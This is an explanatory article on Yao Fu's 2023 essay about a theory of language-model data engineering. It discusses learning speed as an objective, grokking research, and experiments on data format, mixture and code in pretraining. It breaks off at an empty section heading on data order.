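# Yao Fu's 2023 essay on a theory of language model data engineering

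## What did Yao Fu set out to explain?

Data engineering for large language models is the choice and preparation of the text they learn from. In September 2023 Yao Fu, a computer scientist, published an essay on his Notion site about the theory behind it, "An Initial Exploration of Theoretical Support for Language Model Data Engineering", labelled "Part 1: Pretraining". Researchers and open-source developers were then shifting their attention from the design of models to the quality of data, and Fu (2023) thought that they had left their goal vague. He opened by asking what precisely people mean by "better" data, and what they are optimising when they say they optimise its composition. His answer for pretraining, the main stage of training, is that data is better when a model learns faster from it.

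Fu was a doctoral student at the University of Edinburgh when he wrote the essay. He worked there with Mirella Lapata from 2020 to 2024, after degrees at Peking University and Columbia. In *About Yao Fu*, he describes his research on complex reasoning and on models that handle long texts, and says his blog contains an early statement of the connection between code and reasoning.

### The terms of the question

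A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers cut a large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The next-word prediction loss is the average penalty for the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next. For a text of N tokens it is

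L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where xᵢ is the token at position i. With natural logarithms, a model that gave the right token a probability of one half pays about 0.69 for it, and one that gave it one in a hundred pays about 4.6. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so as to lower the loss. A plot of the loss against the number of steps is the learning curve.

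OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, trained on 300 billion tokens of text, and recent open models train on more than 30 trillion, according to Chen's *Tutorial* (2025). Nobody can judge each document by hand at that scale, so developers make broader choices about the data.

One of these is the data mixture, the share of the text that comes from each source. GPT-3's mixture was roughly 60 per cent filtered web pages from a collection called C4, 22 per cent from a second web collection, 16 per cent books and 3 per cent Wikipedia. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Data Mixing Laws* that developers still set these proportions by rules of thumb, although they strongly affect what the finished model can do. Data format is the way a given piece of content is written. For example, a sum can appear as "47 + 38 = 85" or with the carrying written out. The data curriculum is the order in which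 kinds of data appear during training. Many developers now save their best material for a late phase of pretraining, and Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2026), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, ask what principle should determine where that material goes.

After pretraining, a language model can continue a text but does not reliably answer requests. Developers therefore train it further on pairs of requests and good responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning or instruction tuning. Many then add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's outputs and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

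### The 2022 essay on GPT's abilities

Fu's question about data grew out of an earlier one about how finished models got their abilities. On 11 December 2022, less than two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he published "How does GPT Obtain its Ability?" with Hao Peng and Tushar Khot, based on work at the Allen Institute for AI. Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) had begun writing three days earlier, and hoped the essay would help open-source developers reproduce GPT-3.5, the model family that included ChatGPT. A Chinese edition, *拆解追溯 GPT-3.5 各项能力的起源* (roughly, "Tracing the origins of GPT-3.5's abilities"), followed within a week.

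OpenAI had disclosed only part of how it trained these models, so the three worked from its papers and documentation, from published test results and from the models' behaviour. They put the models in order, inferred what each round of training had added, and credited that addition with whatever the new model could do that the old one could not. In outline, Fu and colleagues arrived at this family tree:

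| Model | Date | What training probably added | What changed in the model's abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (the first GPT-3) | 2020 | Pretraining on 300 billion tokens | Fluent text, world knowledge, learning from examples in the prompt |
| code-cushman-001 | Codex paper of July 2021 | Training mainly on code, in a 12-billion-parameter model | Writes code and can reason, but weak on ordinary text |
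| text-davinci-001 | Instruction-tuning paper of March 2022 | Instruction tuning, mainly on text | Follows instructions, reasons poorly |
| code-davinci-002 | Between April and July 2022 | Text and code together, probably with instructions | Strong at code, text and multi-step reasoning |
| text-davinci-002 | May to June 2022 | Supervised instruction tuning of code-davinci-002 | Better without examples in the prompt, worse with them |
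| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | RLHF | Longer answers, some recovery in learning from examples |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | RLHF for dialogue | Keeps track of a conversation, declines some questions, learns little from examples |

Fu and colleagues traced the model's basic abilities to pretraining. They said its world knowledge came from the training text and was stored in its 175 billion parameters. They could not explain in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, but they thought it might have arisen because examples of the same task sat next to one another in the training batches. This idea concerns the order of the data, one of the three things Fu would ask developers to optimise a year later.

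Fu and colleagues argued that instruction tuning and RLHF unlock abilities a model already has rather than inject new ones. They based this on how little tuning was needed. OpenAI's paper reported only 77,000 instruction examples, and the instruction tuning of Flan-PaLM, a Google model, took 0.4 per cent of the computation used in its pretraining. This evidence is indirect, since a small dataset could still teach something new, and they classed the claim as a hypothesis, though a very strong one. Their evidence on RLHF was weaker. Outsiders could not yet run standard tests on ChatGPT through OpenAI's API, so the comparison of the newest models relied on what the research community had noticed in use. They also found that tuning could reduce performance. On many benchmarks, code-davinci-002 beat the tuned models derived from it, a loss that OpenAI's researchers had named the alignment tax.

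Code differed because there was so much of it. The code in the Codex paper came to 159 gigabytes, about 28 per cent of the size of GPT-3's original training data. That is enough to inject an ability, and Fu and colleagues conjectured that it had injected chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. They said this ability was likely "a magical side product of training on code".

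Fu and colleagues' evidence was a pattern across models. The first GPT-3 was not trained on code and could not reason in this way. Text-davinci-001 had instruction tuning and did it badly. Fu and colleagues first wrote that it could not do it at all, but Denny Zhou of Google Brain corrected them. PaLM could do it, and its training data included some code, which they put at 5 per cent in one passage and 8 per cent in another. Code-davinci-002 could also do it, and then had the best results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HELM, a large evaluation from Stanford, also showed strong reasoning in models trained on code, including the small code-cushman-001.

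They suggested that code might have this effect because a procedure in a program resembles a step-by-step solution, and object-oriented programming, which builds a program out of self-contained parts, resembles dividing a hard task into easier ones. Peter Liu of Google Brain added that the next word in ordinary language usually depends on nearby words, while a programmer has to close a bracket opened long before or call a function defined far away. Code may therefore train a model to keep track of distant text. Fu and colleagues left that idea for others to test.

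### Why the comparison could not isolate a cause

Showing that code caused the improvement would require two models that differ only in their training on code, but OpenAI's models differed in many other ways. Fu and colleagues think code-davinci-002 was probably not built from the first GPT-3. Its training data ran to 2021, while GPT-3's web text ended in 2019. Its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, was 8,192 tokens, compared with 2,048 for GPT-3. It may also have been much larger, if OpenAI used a design in which only part of the network processes each token. It is also unclear whether it was a base model, since Fu and colleagues call it one in one passage and say in another that it was probably tuned on instructions.

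Any of these changes could have improved reasoning. Size is the obvious rival explanation, because the glossary in the Chinese edition defines an emergent ability as one that small models lack and that appears only above a certain scale. Fu and colleagues' best evidence against it is that code-cushman-001 sometimes reasoned better than text-davinci-001 despite being smaller. Size cannot explain that result. But text-davinci-001 had also gone through instruction tuning, which by their own account can reduce a model's ability, so this comparison does not settle what improved reasoning either.

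They acknowledged that the observations were correlations and that there was "no hard evidence" that code was the reason. In a list of questions and answers at the end, they graded their main claims. They considered it a conclusion, supported by at least four papers, that instruction tuning at scale lets a model handle unfamiliar tasks. They considered it an educated guess that GPT-3.5 came from a different and larger base model. They called the code claim "a hypothesis we tend to believe", by which they meant that the evidence was positive but not strong enough. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) likewise place the essay among observational studies that look at the effect of code after the fact.

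Fu and colleagues proposed a better comparison, between code-cushman-001 and two Google models, T5 and its instruction-tuned version FlanT5. All three have 11 or 12 billion parameters and trained on similar web text, and the essay counts code and instruction tuning as the only differences. But T5 also has a different architecture from the GPT models, and it learned by filling gaps in a passage rather than by predicting the next word. A clean test would require training two models of the same design and size from scratch, for equally long, on text with different shares of code. Two years later Fu was still calling the idea a hypothesis. Fu (2024) saw its merit in having prompted others to do research, and added that asking the correct question matters as much as answering it.

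### From tracing abilities to stating an objective

The 2022 essay worked backwards from finished models to the training that might explain them. The 2023 essay starts with a developer who has not yet trained a model, and asks what that developer should choose and for what purpose. The change matters because knowing which data sources help is not enough to plan training. Even if code does improve reasoning, a developer still has to decide how much code to include, in what form and at what point in training, and needs a way to measure which plan is better.

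The usual measure is the loss of the finished model. The slides *One-shot/static data mixing*, hosted by the University of Michigan, give the standard form of the problem. There are M sources of data, and π is a list of M shares that add up to one. A training algorithm A turns a mixture π into a model A[π], and K different measures of loss, L₁ to L_K, score that model. The task is then

min over π of (L₁(A[π]), …, L_K(A[π])).

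With several losses, there is generally no single best mixture, because a larger share of code may lower the loss on code but raise it on prose. Every score in the formula is for the model at the end of training.

Fu departs from this in two ways. He considers the data format and the data curriculum as well as the mixture, and his objective for pretraining is to find the combination of the three that maximises the speed of learning. If L(t) is the loss after t training steps, he wants −dL/dt to be large, which means a steeper learning curve. He also suggests measuring speed by how quickly a model acquires a specific skill, for which he borrows the word "grokking".

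His second objective, for supervised fine-tuning, is to find the smallest set of request-response pairs that covers as much as possible of "the user preference distribution", meaning the whole range of what users ask for and how they like it answered. This fits the 2022 view that fine-tuning only unlocks abilities the model learned in pretraining, in which case a few well-chosen examples of each kind of request might be enough. The objective is mathematically incomplete, because the set that covers the most is usually not the smallest. One has to fix the size and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise size. One would also need a way to measure coverage, which Fu's statement of the objective does not include.

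The third objective, predictable scaling, joins the other two. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to completed training runs, that forecasts the results of larger ones. The familiar kind predicts loss from model size and the amount of data. Fu wants a law that takes the pretraining mixture, the scale of the model, the fine-tuning mixture and the training algorithm. Before anyone runs the experiment, it would predict the loss on held-out pretraining text, the model's performance on particular tasks and human ratings of its answers. Elsewhere in the introduction, he states this goal even more strongly, as a forecast for "every single task".

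Fu presents these as goals. "We do NOT propose specific methods for optimizing data," he writes. He thought understanding the problem mattered as much as solving it, and he aimed to use recent findings to define it. He began writing on 20 August 2023 and released the essay on 5 September. He thanks Ziming Liu of MIT, Junxian He of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Ruibo Liu of Google DeepMind, and Hao Peng, his co-author of the year before, by then at the University of Illinois, for discussions. The copy of the essay consulted here breaks off early in its second section, just after Fu defines grokking as the point in training where a model "suddenly learns a skill" and goes from memorisation to generalisation.

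## Why measure the speed of learning, and can grokking do it?

When choosing data, Fu prioritizes fast learning over a low final loss, and he suggests measuring how quickly a model learns particular skills as an alternative to the loss. He still calls the loss informative because it is connected to lossless compression. A program that uses a model to compress text needs about −log₂ p bits for a token the model assigned probability p, so a lower loss means a smaller compressed file.

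### Speed against final loss

Learning speed and final loss are more closely related targets than Fu's wording suggests. Models of the same design start with about the same loss, and the total fall in loss over a run is the average speed multiplied by the length of the run. If two such models train for the same length of time and are measured on the same text, the one with the higher average speed also has the lower final loss. Speed becomes a separate goal when the developer cares how soon a model reaches a certain level, or has not yet decided how long to train.

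To compare how fast a model learns from different corpora, a developer has to measure the loss on the same text each time. A corpus full of repeated boilerplate gives a very steep curve if the developer measures the loss on that corpus, because boilerplate is easy to predict. A test of skill avoids this problem because its questions, such as a set of three-digit sums, stay the same whatever the model trained on.

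Fu gives no formula for the speed of acquiring skills. The following notation is an interpretation of his idea and not his own. Let d be a choice of data (mixture, format and order), let k be a skill, and let A_k(t, d) be the accuracy on held-out examples of that skill after t training steps. The time to acquire the skill is the first step at which accuracy reaches a threshold τ_k:

T_k(d) = min { t : A_k(t, d) ≥ τ_k }.

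The developer then looks for the data that minimises a weighted sum over skills,

J(d) = Σ w_k T_k(d),

where w_k is the importance of skill k. Somebody has to choose the skills, the thresholds and the weights, and a different choice can change which data wins.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, use almost the same measure of learning speed for small arithmetic models. They count the passes through the training data until accuracy on unseen examples first reaches 99 per cent, and they discard runs that never reach it. A developer comparing data mixtures would have to keep those runs, so that a mixture that never produces a skill ranks last instead of dropping out of the comparison.

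An invented example shows how speed and final quality can disagree. Suppose that two mixtures give these losses on the same held-out text, with t in thousands of steps:

L_A(t) = 2.4 + 7.6 / (1 + t)

L_B(t) = 2.0 + 8.0 / (1 + t/4)

| | Mixture A | Mixture B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the start | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Loss after 10,000 steps | 3.09 | 4.29 |
| Loss after 56,000 steps | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Loss after 100,000 steps | 2.48 | 2.31 |
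| Steps to reach a loss of 3.0 | 11,700 | 28,000 |
| Steps to reach a loss of 2.6 | 37,000 | 49,300 |
| Steps to reach a loss of 2.4 | never | 76,000 |

Suppose also that a model learns to add when its loss reaches 3.0 and to translate when it reaches 2.6. With a weight of one half on each skill, J is about 24,300 steps for A and 38,700 for B. A is better on speed, although B has the lower loss after 100,000 steps. For a developer who can train for fewer than 56,000 steps, A is better by either measure. But if the list of skills also includes one that appears only at a loss of 2.4, A never acquires it and B is better on speed too. So speed is a safe guide only if the list includes the hard skills.

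### What counts as grokking

Researchers first noticed grokking in models far smaller than any commercial language model. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to fill in tables of arithmetic. Their model had only about 400,000 parameters. One task was division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. In this arithmetic, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps round to 1. The researchers gave the model each number as an unrelated symbol, so it had to learn the structure from the equations. They trained it on half of the table and tested it on the other half.

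The model reached near-perfect accuracy on the training half in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalising until step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to match that accuracy. The researchers had switched off weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin.

Their results on data size most clearly support Fu's interest in speed. Across a range of training-set sizes, the models all reached 100 per cent accuracy on unseen equations, so final accuracy did not distinguish the datasets, but the time taken to reach it varied greatly. In a task on permutations of five objects, with 25 to 30 per cent of the table as training data, removing 1 per cent of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. With larger training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen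 equations rose at closer to the same time.

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) defines grokking with numerical thresholds. Fu thanks its first author, Ziming Liu. A model has learned the task if its accuracy on both training and validation examples passes 90 per cent within 100,000 steps. If validation accuracy passes that mark less than 1,000 steps after training accuracy does, the result is "comprehension", or ordinary learning. If the gap is 1,000 steps or more, it is grokking. The other two outcomes are "memorization", where the model passes only on the training examples, and "confusion", where it passes on neither.

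Other researchers define grokking differently. Song and Ye count a run as grokking if it reaches 98 per cent validation accuracy after it reaches 99 per cent training accuracy, however short the delay. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), a run counts as grokking if it ends above 95 per cent accuracy on both sets and its validation accuracy was still below 50 per cent when its training accuracy reached 95 per cent.

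Fu's definition is looser than all of these because he sets no accuracy threshold or minimum delay. He does require a sudden rise in accuracy, whereas under Liu and colleagues' limits a model could climb slowly to 90 per cent and still qualify.

"The speed of grokking" could mean the delay between fitting the training examples and generalising, or the total time T_k the model takes to acquire the skill. Suppose one model fits its training examples at step 1,000 and generalises at step 5,000, while another does both at step 8,000. The second model shows no grokking in the strict sense, yet it takes longer to acquire the skill. A developer who minimised the delay would choose this slower learner, so the total time is the more useful measure. Fu's description of the speed as how fast the model obtains the skill also suggests this reading.

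Song and Ye's experiments support that choice. Song and Ye treat grokking as a race between generalising and memorising, and they measure memorising time on a random dataset of equal complexity. Small models generalised first and showed no delay, even when they had the capacity to memorise. As models grew, the time to memorise fell more steeply than the time to generalise, and consistent grokking began near the size where the two times crossed. The delay can therefore grow because a model memorises faster, even if it learns the skill no more slowly. Liu and colleagues also removed the delay by tuning the training settings, so the best training run may contain no grokking.

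Accuracy also has a weakness as a measure of learning speed. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, a 2026 conference paper on reasoning in transformers, reports that high accuracy on unseen cases and the formation of a particular reasoning path can occur independently. T_k marks the time of a test result, but the mechanism a developer hopes is behind that result may form earlier, later or never.

### Sudden skills under a smooth curve

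In large training runs the loss usually falls smoothly, though we might expect it to fall in steps if models acquire skills suddenly. When Fu promises to discuss the connection between grokking and next-word prediction loss later in his essay, he does not name a model of it. One was already available in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* by Michaud, Ziming Liu and colleagues (2023).

Michaud and colleagues suppose that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A model either has a given quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. They assume that the k-th quantum helps with a share p_k of predictions, where

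p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1).

Here α is a positive number that sets how quickly the frequencies fall, and ζ(α+1) is the sum 1 + 1/2^(α+1) + 1/3^(α+1) + …, which makes the shares add up to one. If the loss on the relevant predictions falls from b to a when the model learns a quantum, then the average loss after n quanta is approximately

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)) × n^−α.

With α = 1, b = 4 and a = 1, the first four quanta cover 60.8, 15.2, 6.8 and 3.8 per cent of predictions. The average loss starts at 4 and falls to 2.18, 1.72, 1.52 and 1.40 as the model learns them. The tenth quantum lowers the average by only 0.018, even though the loss on the predictions that need it falls by the full 3 points. A developer who watched only the average would hardly notice when the model learned the tenth skill, which is a good reason to test skills separately, especially rare ones.

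Michaud and colleagues also propose that the number of training steps needed to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p_k. If α = 1 and the first quantum takes 1,000 steps, the second is learned at step 4,000, the third at 9,000 and the tenth at 100,000. The later drops in loss are so small and far apart that the curve looks smooth.

Taken literally, the rule can be used to choose a data mixture under Fu's objective. If a corpus exercises only two skills, one in 80 per cent of the text and the other in 20 per cent, their learning times are proportional to 1/0.8 and 1/0.2, or 1.25 and 5, which add up to 6.25. Equal shares give 2 and 2, a total of 4, so if the two skills have equal weights, the developer should even out the mixture.

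The evidence for the theory is strong on an artificial task and weaker on language. Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 small puzzles with power-law frequencies. The loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different puzzles, while the average loss fell smoothly. In Pythia, a family of open language models, the loss on some tokens dropped abruptly at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. This fits the theory only if most predictions depend on many quanta at once. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

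A later model, in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel, in which case T_k would depend heavily on the choice of threshold. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, instead observed skills arriving in sequence, some starting just as others finished. One cause is that some skills build on others. The simple 1/p_k rule would then fail, because more examples of an advanced skill would not help until the model had learned the basic one.

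### Grokking with real text

Four months after his essay, Fu co-authored a paper on an attempt to produce grokking on ordinary text. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that there is a minimum amount of data below which a model only memorises. With close to that amount, the model memorises first and generalises much later. With far more data, it does both at about the same time.

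They first repeated the arithmetic experiment with addition modulo 113 and a one-layer transformer. With 1,000 or 1,500 training sums, accuracy on unseen sums stayed below 50 per cent. At the critical dataset size, the model memorised the training sums within 500 steps and generalised at about step 3,500. With more data, it generalised at about step 500.

For real text, they trained a one-layer model to label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The model fitted nearly all its training reviews while its accuracy on new ones stayed at chance, about 50 per cent. After roughly 350,000 steps, accuracy on new reviews jumped to about 87 per cent. The transition was smoother than in arithmetic, and above the critical size the time to generalise stayed around 400,000 steps instead of falling sharply. On the much larger Yelp set of 352,000 training reviews, grokking appeared clearly only when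 the researchers cut the data to 10 per cent.

They also had to alter the training. Following a method from *Omnigrok* by Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), they multiplied the model's initial parameters by ten, set weight decay to a low 0.01 and turned off dropout, a common safeguard against memorising. A model with such large parameters can fit the training set quickly, after which the loss gives it almost no reason to change. Only weight decay keeps shrinking the parameters. Zhu and colleagues estimate the time to generalise as

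t ≈ ln(w₀ / w*) / γ,

where w₀ is the initial size of the parameters, w* is the size at which the model generalises, and γ is the rate of decay. Starting ten times larger adds about 2.3/γ to the wait, and halving γ doubles the whole of it.

The researchers therefore created much of the delay themselves, so the 350,000 steps are a poor guide to how long a normal model needs to learn the same task. They describe their setup as a "slow" version of modern training and conjecture that large models also grok, but too fast for anyone to see. Their experiments cannot test this, because the models trained on reviews learned to classify rather than predict the next word, and saw the same examples many times. The researchers also removed data at random, which keeps its composition roughly constant, while Fu's essay is about changing the composition. The study does support the narrower claim that the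 amount of data can change how long a model takes to acquire a skill.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters that its developers had trained in the usual way. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) published the study in 2026 as *Grokking in Pretraining?*. OLMoE divides much of its network into "experts" and sends each token through only a few of them. It saw most of its training text just once, so it could not memorise by repetition as the arithmetic models did.

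Li and colleagues took ten evenly spaced checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, and tested them on mathematics, code, commonsense questions and organic chemistry. For each area they used 10,000 pieces of training text and 10,000 test questions. They counted a piece of text as memorised once its loss fell below a small threshold and stayed near its final value. To measure generalisation, they lightly instruction-tuned each checkpoint and ran the tests. They then paired groups of training text with similar test questions.

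In the mathematics pairs shown, test accuracy rose well after the loss on the matching text had settled. The loss settled at different times for different groups of text, whereas in the arithmetic experiments the model grokked everything at once. Groups that settled later also had longer delays before the related test scores improved. This means a pretraining run has no single speed of grokking, and a developer applying Fu's theory would need a separate T_k for each skill.

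The study is weaker evidence that the gains were sudden. With only ten checkpoints, a leap looks the same as steady improvement over a tenth of the run. Li and colleagues also focused on test questions that the model came to answer consistently by the end, which guarantees some generalisation in the sample. They acknowledge that the loss on a passage can settle before the model has seen it, so "memorised" is a loose word here. And the model can improve on two similar texts at different times without one improvement causing the other.

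Their comparison with the loss, which used only checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, is more useful to Fu. If the loss were a good guide to accuracy, the two should have a strong negative correlation. The correlation for training loss was −0.04 in mathematics and −0.07 in code, and it was positive in the other two areas. A measure of how consistently the model routed text through its experts had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 with accuracy. These figures are rough because there were so few checkpoints, but they show that late changes in average loss can fail to reflect changes in skill.

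### Does equal loss mean equal skill?

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) offer contrary evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 sets of tasks in English and Chinese. Models with the same pretraining loss scored about the same, regardless of their size or how many tokens they were trained on. Four of the sets, made up of exam questions and math word problems, were harder. On these, the three models they followed through long training runs did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved.

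Du and colleagues suggest a connection with grokking, because a model can fit one pattern, such as addition, while still fitting the corpus as a whole poorly. But their result also counts against Fu's alternative measure. If every skill appears at a fixed loss, T_k is just the time when the loss curve crosses that level, so measuring skills separately would take more work and add noise without adding information.

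The objection holds only when the data stays the same. Du and colleagues kept the corpus, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the architecture fixed, and they warn that losses from different corpora are not directly comparable. Fu, however, wants to compare corpora. Testing every model on one public validation set, as Du and colleagues suggest, would make the losses comparable, but models with the same loss could still have different skills. On a set that is half code and half prose, a model with losses of 1.0 on code and 3.0 on prose has the same average as one with 1.6 and 2.4, but it would probably write better programs. Du and colleagues also cite Shin and colleagues, who found that when the pretraining corpus changes, a lower loss does not always bring better learning from examples in the prompt.

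## Do mixture, format and order change how fast a model learns?

Format is the easiest of Fu's three choices to test, because an experimenter can keep the content of every example and change only how it is written. Mixture is harder, because within a fixed budget, adding more of one kind of text means using less of another. Order is the hardest, because sorting a corpus usually makes its mixture vary between stages of training.

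### Format: one sum written four ways

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained a transformer with 10.6 million parameters to add two numbers of up to three digits. The model started from random parameters and trained only on sums, using ordinary next-token prediction with each character as a token. In the table, A is the digit to write down and C is the carry.

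| Format | How 128 + 367 appears | Examples needed for perfect accuracy | Tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 128+367=495 | Not reached; slightly over 85 per cent with 10,000 | 13 |
| Reversed | 128+367=594, with a marker at each end | About 2,500 | 15 |
| Short working | A→5, C→1; A→9, C→0; A→4, C→0; 495 | 2,000 | 64 |
| Full working | As above, but with each step spelled out (8+7+0=15, then 2+6+1=9, then 1+3+0=4) and the remaining digits restated | 1,000 | 281 |

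The figure for the reversed format is uncertain, because another passage of the paper puts it at more than 4,000.

In the plain format, the model has to produce the hundreds digit first, and that digit can depend on every digit of the question. For example, 128 + 371 is 499, but 128 + 372 is 500. In the reversed format, each digit of the answer depends only on two digits of the question and a carry, which is a much simpler rule to learn.

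Here, format changed both how fast the model learned and its final result, although the model can get past its plateau on the plain format. When Lee and colleagues mixed the sums with Shakespeare and put a few solved examples in the prompt, the model became almost perfect at plain addition after 40,000 training examples. In another test, they replaced the digits and carries in the short working with random ones but left the answers correct. The model needed more examples but still reached full accuracy, so this change affected only speed.

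At the thresholds in the table, full working needs the fewest examples of the three formats but the most tokens. The reversed format takes about 37,500 tokens, the short working 128,000 and the full working 281,000. Large pretraining runs normally process a fixed number of tokens at each step, so the token count is closer to what Fu means by speed.

The best format also depends on the model's earlier training data. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on 1,000 examples of each format. Reversing the digits of the answers raised its accuracy on addition from 34 to 80.9 per cent, but lowered it on subtraction from 84.8 to 66 per cent. They suspect the model had to unlearn the plain arithmetic in its pretraining data. Examples with full working gave 99.5 per cent accuracy on both.

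These models learned a narrower skill than "addition" implies. A small model trained on one-digit and three-digit sums could not add two-digit numbers. The time to acquire a skill, T_k, therefore depends on how broadly one defines the skill when testing for it.

### Mixture: slower, or never

Halving a subject's share of the corpus should double the time a model needs to learn it, according to Michaud and colleagues' 1/p_k rule. Gu, Lyu and colleagues found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) that this holds only above a certain share. They invented biographies, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, and mixed them into ordinary web text. They counted a fact as learned if the model could complete a sentence about the person with exactly the right words.

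A model with 70 million parameters was trained on 32 billion tokens, including text from a set of 320,000 biographies. Its accuracy on the biographies stayed near zero when they made up 10 to 25 per cent of the text, and began to climb steadily only above 30 per cent. A model with 410 million parameters, given four times as many biographies, learned almost none at a share of 30 per cent but got 80 per cent of the facts right at 40 per cent. When the share of biographies was fixed, there was a similar threshold in model size. Models below it learned almost nothing, while larger ones quickly passed 60 per cent accuracy.

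When biographies made up 20 per cent of the mixture, the 70-million-parameter model's accuracy remained near zero even after Gu and colleagues trained it on 512 billion tokens, 16 times the original length. For shares above 40 per cent, the training needed to reach a given accuracy grew in proportion to 1/r, where r is the share of biographies. Below 40 per cent, it grew much faster as the share fell. At 25 per cent, the model needed more than 2.9 times the training predicted by a power law fitted to the larger shares.

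Their explanation is that a small model has limited capacity and spends it where it lowers the average loss most. In simplified form, suppose the loss on web text falls with model size M as A·M^−α + C, and each unit of capacity spent on biographies lowers the loss on them by p. Storing biographies is then worthwhile only if

r p > (1 − r) α A M^−(α+1).

The left side is what the model gains by storing a little more biographical information, and the right side is what it gains by modelling web text a little better. Either a larger share of biographies in the mixture or a larger model can make the left side exceed the right. Below the threshold, extra training does not help the model learn the biographies, because it gains more by using its capacity for web text.

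The value of p rises with how often each fact recurs, so Gu and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to discard some biographies so that the rest recurred more often. The other was to change the format by adding compact rewrites. With either remedy, models memorised significantly more biographies at the same low share. The researchers also found thresholds in a small reasoning task that involved calculating the slope of a line between two points, so the effect is not confined to memorised facts.

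Scarcity slowed learning much less in *Physics of Skill Learning*. Liu and colleagues trained a small network on two unrelated puzzles, one with a tenth of the other's training signal. The network learned the rarer puzzle second, but took only about twice as long to learn it, rather than ten times as long.

Liu and colleagues trace this to the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes to the parameters. Under plain gradient descent, a weak signal produces small changes, and in their simplified model the learning time grows roughly as 1/p₂, where p₂ is the frequency of the rarer skill. Another optimiser, SignGD, uses the direction of each change but not its size. The common skill dominates the direction until the network has learned it, and then the network learns the rare skill in full-sized steps. The rare skill therefore takes at most about twice as long as the common one, however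 rare it is. Adam, a widely used optimiser, falls between the two.

Capacity probably explains why the two studies differ. Liu and colleagues' simplified model had room for both skills, so it still learned the rare one, only later. Gu and colleagues' smaller models did not have room for everything. Cutting a skill's share can therefore double T_k or make it practically infinite, depending on model size and the optimiser.

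### Does code in the mixture improve reasoning?

Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of the 2022 conjecture that training on code taught GPT-3.5 to reason. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, they built a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and pretrained models from scratch with and without its standalone programs. When they removed the programs, they added proportionally more of all the other data to keep the total amount of training the same.

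As expected, the models with code were better at programming, but they scored 14.38 per cent lower on average in mathematics than the models without code. The drop was largest on hard problems, at 47 per cent on OlympiadBench and 23 per cent on MATH. On the easier GSM8K, which Fu and colleagues cited in 2022, the models with code scored only 0.4 per cent higher.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the conjecture, but it does not show that code harms reasoning. The models trained without code saw more mathematics, which was part of the material that replaced it. The experiment tests whether it is better to train on code or on more of the rest of the corpus, which is the practical question for a developer with a fixed training budget.

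Zhao and colleagues also kept text that mixes code with explanation, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages, in both versions. They think earlier studies credited code with benefits that came from this mixed material. In one of those studies, Aryabumi and colleagues got the best overall results with about 25 per cent code, but they counted web markup as code.

A second experiment gives Fu's reasoning some support. Zhao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell code from other text and used it to select mathematical documents with a code-like structure. These documents set out more intermediate steps than ordinary mathematical text. The researchers replaced other mathematical text with them, without raising the share of mathematics in the corpus. Average performance on mathematics rose by 17.56 per cent and programming fell by about 1 per cent, although GSM8K scores dropped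 by 6.29 per cent. Perhaps code helps because it resembles a step-by-step solution, as Fu and colleagues guessed, and developers can get that structure from text other than programs. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of format, because the selected documents were also several times longer and had different content.

The effect of code on other abilities is mixed. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares mixtures with 25, 35 and 45 per cent code. In models with a billion parameters, a larger share of code was correlated with lower scores on two tests of physical common sense (−0.94 and −0.77) and higher scores on a test of social reasoning (0.51). Zhao and colleagues likewise found that code lowered scores on the same two physical tests, by a little over 2 per cent. Their comparison of models with and without code reports scores at the end of training, so it does not show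 whether code helps a model acquire reasoning sooner, which Fu's objective would measure.

### Order: what should come first?

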